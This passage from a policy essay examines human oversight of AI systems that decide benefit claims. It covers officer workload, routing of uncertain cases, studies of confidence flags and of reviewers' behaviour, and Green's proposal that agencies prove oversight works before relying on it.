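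A benefits officer could similarly decide once how to treat seasonal earnings and let the system apply that decision to 60 claims. The officer could then spend nine hours on one question instead of nine minutes on each of 60 files. Similar claims would be treated alike, but a single mistake would affect 60 people, and the officer would not see the unusual facts of any one claim.

Limiting the number of claims per officer is the most direct way to address the shortage of time. Reading all 1,000 claims carefully would take 667 hours, or the work of four or five officers. If this raised the hit rate from 50% to 90%, it would catch 12 more errors, each requiring about 43 extra hours of review. That may be worthwhile when a claimant's rent is at stake, but not for small sums. Lipsky observed that agencies tend to use extra staff to serve more people at the same standard, so the agency would have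 to hold each officer to about 225 claims a month as well as hire more officers. Without the extra officers, claimants would wait longer. Officers would still have to treat claimants both alike and as individuals, but they would have time to apply the rules and then consider whether the rules fit the case.

### Sending only uncertain cases to people

Selective routing gives an officer more time for each claim they review without hiring anyone. If the AI flags 225 of 1,000 claims as uncertain and decides the other 775 alone, the officer has 40 minutes for each flagged claim, instead of nine minutes for every claim. Suppose the flagged claims contain 20 of the 30 errors and the officer catches 16 of them. An officer who reviewed every claim would have to catch more than 53% of the errors to do better. With routing, the officer also sees only about 205 correct proposals that they could mistakenly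 override, instead of 970.

No reviewer then sees the ten confident errors, and there could be many more than ten if the flags are poor. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 parliamentary questions into 21 topics, using eight setups that were about equally accurate. In every setup, she flagged any answer with a confidence score below 0.99. In the default setup, this flagged 36% of the answers, including about two-thirds of those that disagreed with human coders. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the same rule flagged only 0.9%, and the unflagged answers were hardly more accurate than the full set (68.7%, compared with 68.5%).

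Part of that failure may be technical, because the score could come from a point in the text before the final answer. But an agency could make the same mistake and see only a short review queue. Asking the model several times would not catch every confident error either, since on 191 questions all eight setups agreed with one another and disagreed with the human coders. Yorke did not observe any reviewers, so her results cover which cases would reach a person but not what that person would do with them.

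An agency can look for confident errors by adding a random sample of unflagged claims to the queue. If 775 claims contain ten errors, a sample of 50 has about an even chance of including none of them, so the agency would have to keep sampling for many months. In the EU, a decision that nobody reviews also counts as an automated decision, so the agency needs a legal basis for it and the claimant has additional rights (section 8).

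Routing can ease the conflict between uniform rules and discretion by applying the rules to routine claims and leaving discretion for the others. However, an AI's uncertainty is a poor guide to which claims need discretion. The system may correctly find, with high confidence, that a claimant missed a deadline but have no record that she was in hospital.

### When overseers start grading

People given an oversight job may not choose sensibly which cases to check, at least at first. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience. Each group had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer.

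Most participants began regrading everything by hand and comparing their marks with the AI's. One said they did this out of habit because the answers looked like an ordinary exam. Participants found the work slow and frustrating, and realised that they could not finish. Checking this thorough avoids routine approval, but nobody could sustain it with a full queue.

Afterwards, the participants suggested checking only some of the tests, such as those with full marks, no marks or unusual answers, or those of students the AI had failed by giving too few points. Some proposed checking the easiest or most enjoyable tests, a shortcut that has little to do with where the errors are. They also cared whether a correction raised or lowered a score. One participant who concentrated on full marks felt bad about taking points away, while another who looked for students the AI had wrongly failed had a better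 experience. Officers might likewise find checking refusals more satisfying than checking payments.

When the groups designed their own software, two left out the accept-or-reject decision for each test and kept only a button to finish the job. One participant wanted to start with the AI's least confident grades, "where they need me most". Without an accept button, nobody signs for a test they have not read, but a law requiring approval of each decision would rule out this design. Faas and colleagues did not measure whether any of these designs helped people catch more errors.

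### Proving that oversight works before relying on it

Green doubts that training and better screens can fully fix human oversight. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check it, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. He also argues that oversight policies have no clear measure of success, because they require both the consistency of rules and the flexibility of discretion but do not address the conflict between the two.

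He proposes *institutional oversight*, in which an agency must justify a high-stakes algorithm before using it. The agency first asks whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the algorithm is, as many critics say of police facial recognition. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can make most decisions that need little discretion. People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the mixed cases, people decide by default, and the algorithm is used only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

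Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to oversee an algorithm must also show that they can do it. He suggests running laboratory experiments with members of the public, then with practitioners, and monitoring the system once it is in use. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would decide whether to accept it. For cities, his model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

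This would address the cause of the conflict of mandates, because the agency would have to decide which claims to settle by rules and which by judgement. It would also shift responsibility from the officer to the people who chose the system. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* gives another reason to test people and AI together: current frameworks call for human oversight but don't examine how AI affects people's decisions.

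The proposal has weaknesses. Experiments take time, and claimants may meanwhile be waiting for decisions that a good system could speed up. Short experiments with frequent errors probably overstate how many errors officers would catch in a real queue (section 3). The evidence can also go out of date quickly. Yorke's eight setups used the same model and were about equally accurate, yet their answers differed on 24% of the questions, so a test of one version may be a poor guide to the next. Green acknowledges that robust public participation remains an open challenge. A council could approve a long technical report as routinely as an officer approves a claim, and benefit claimants may have little influence over the vote.

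Monitoring could also continue after approval. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correcting single outputs in real time from watching a system's overall behaviour and enforcing legal requirements. An analyst with a year of decisions can tell whether the system refuses one group twice as often as another, which an officer who sees one file at a time can't do. The analyst's findings may come too late for people the system has already refused.

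### Dropping the sign-off

Green thinks too much human involvement could make decisions worse where an algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. The best policy in the study by Agarwal and colleagues (section 4) similarly left cases to the AI when its confidence was high. On this view, an agency should remove a sign-off that adds more errors than it catches and use the officer's time elsewhere. The agency would also stop presenting the officer as a safeguard, and its managers would have to answer for the system.

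One objection is that the officer may be the only person who can notice when the system breaks down. The physicians in section 3 became more accurate than the AI once it had deteriorated, even though few realised it had. Sign-off might prevent hundreds of errors in a month when the system fails, even if it adds a few in a normal month. Regular seeded tests and audits of outcomes could replace some of this protection, but only for the kinds of failure the agency has thought of.

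Another objection is that people lose someone who can hear their case. Green cites the philosophical argument that justice for individuals requires human judgement whenever a decision involves ethics and context, and research in which people found evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising. This objection applies even if the system is accurate, because a claimant may have a reason for an exception that no record contains.

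But an officer who spends nine minutes on a file and never speaks to the claimant doesn't hear the case either. Many people with good grounds never appeal, so leaving hearings to the appeals process would not be enough. The agency could pay approved claims automatically and have the officer call every claimant whom the AI proposes to refuse, before any letter goes out. The officer's 150 hours a month would allow an hour for each claimant if there were 150 proposed refusals, or half an hour if there were 300.
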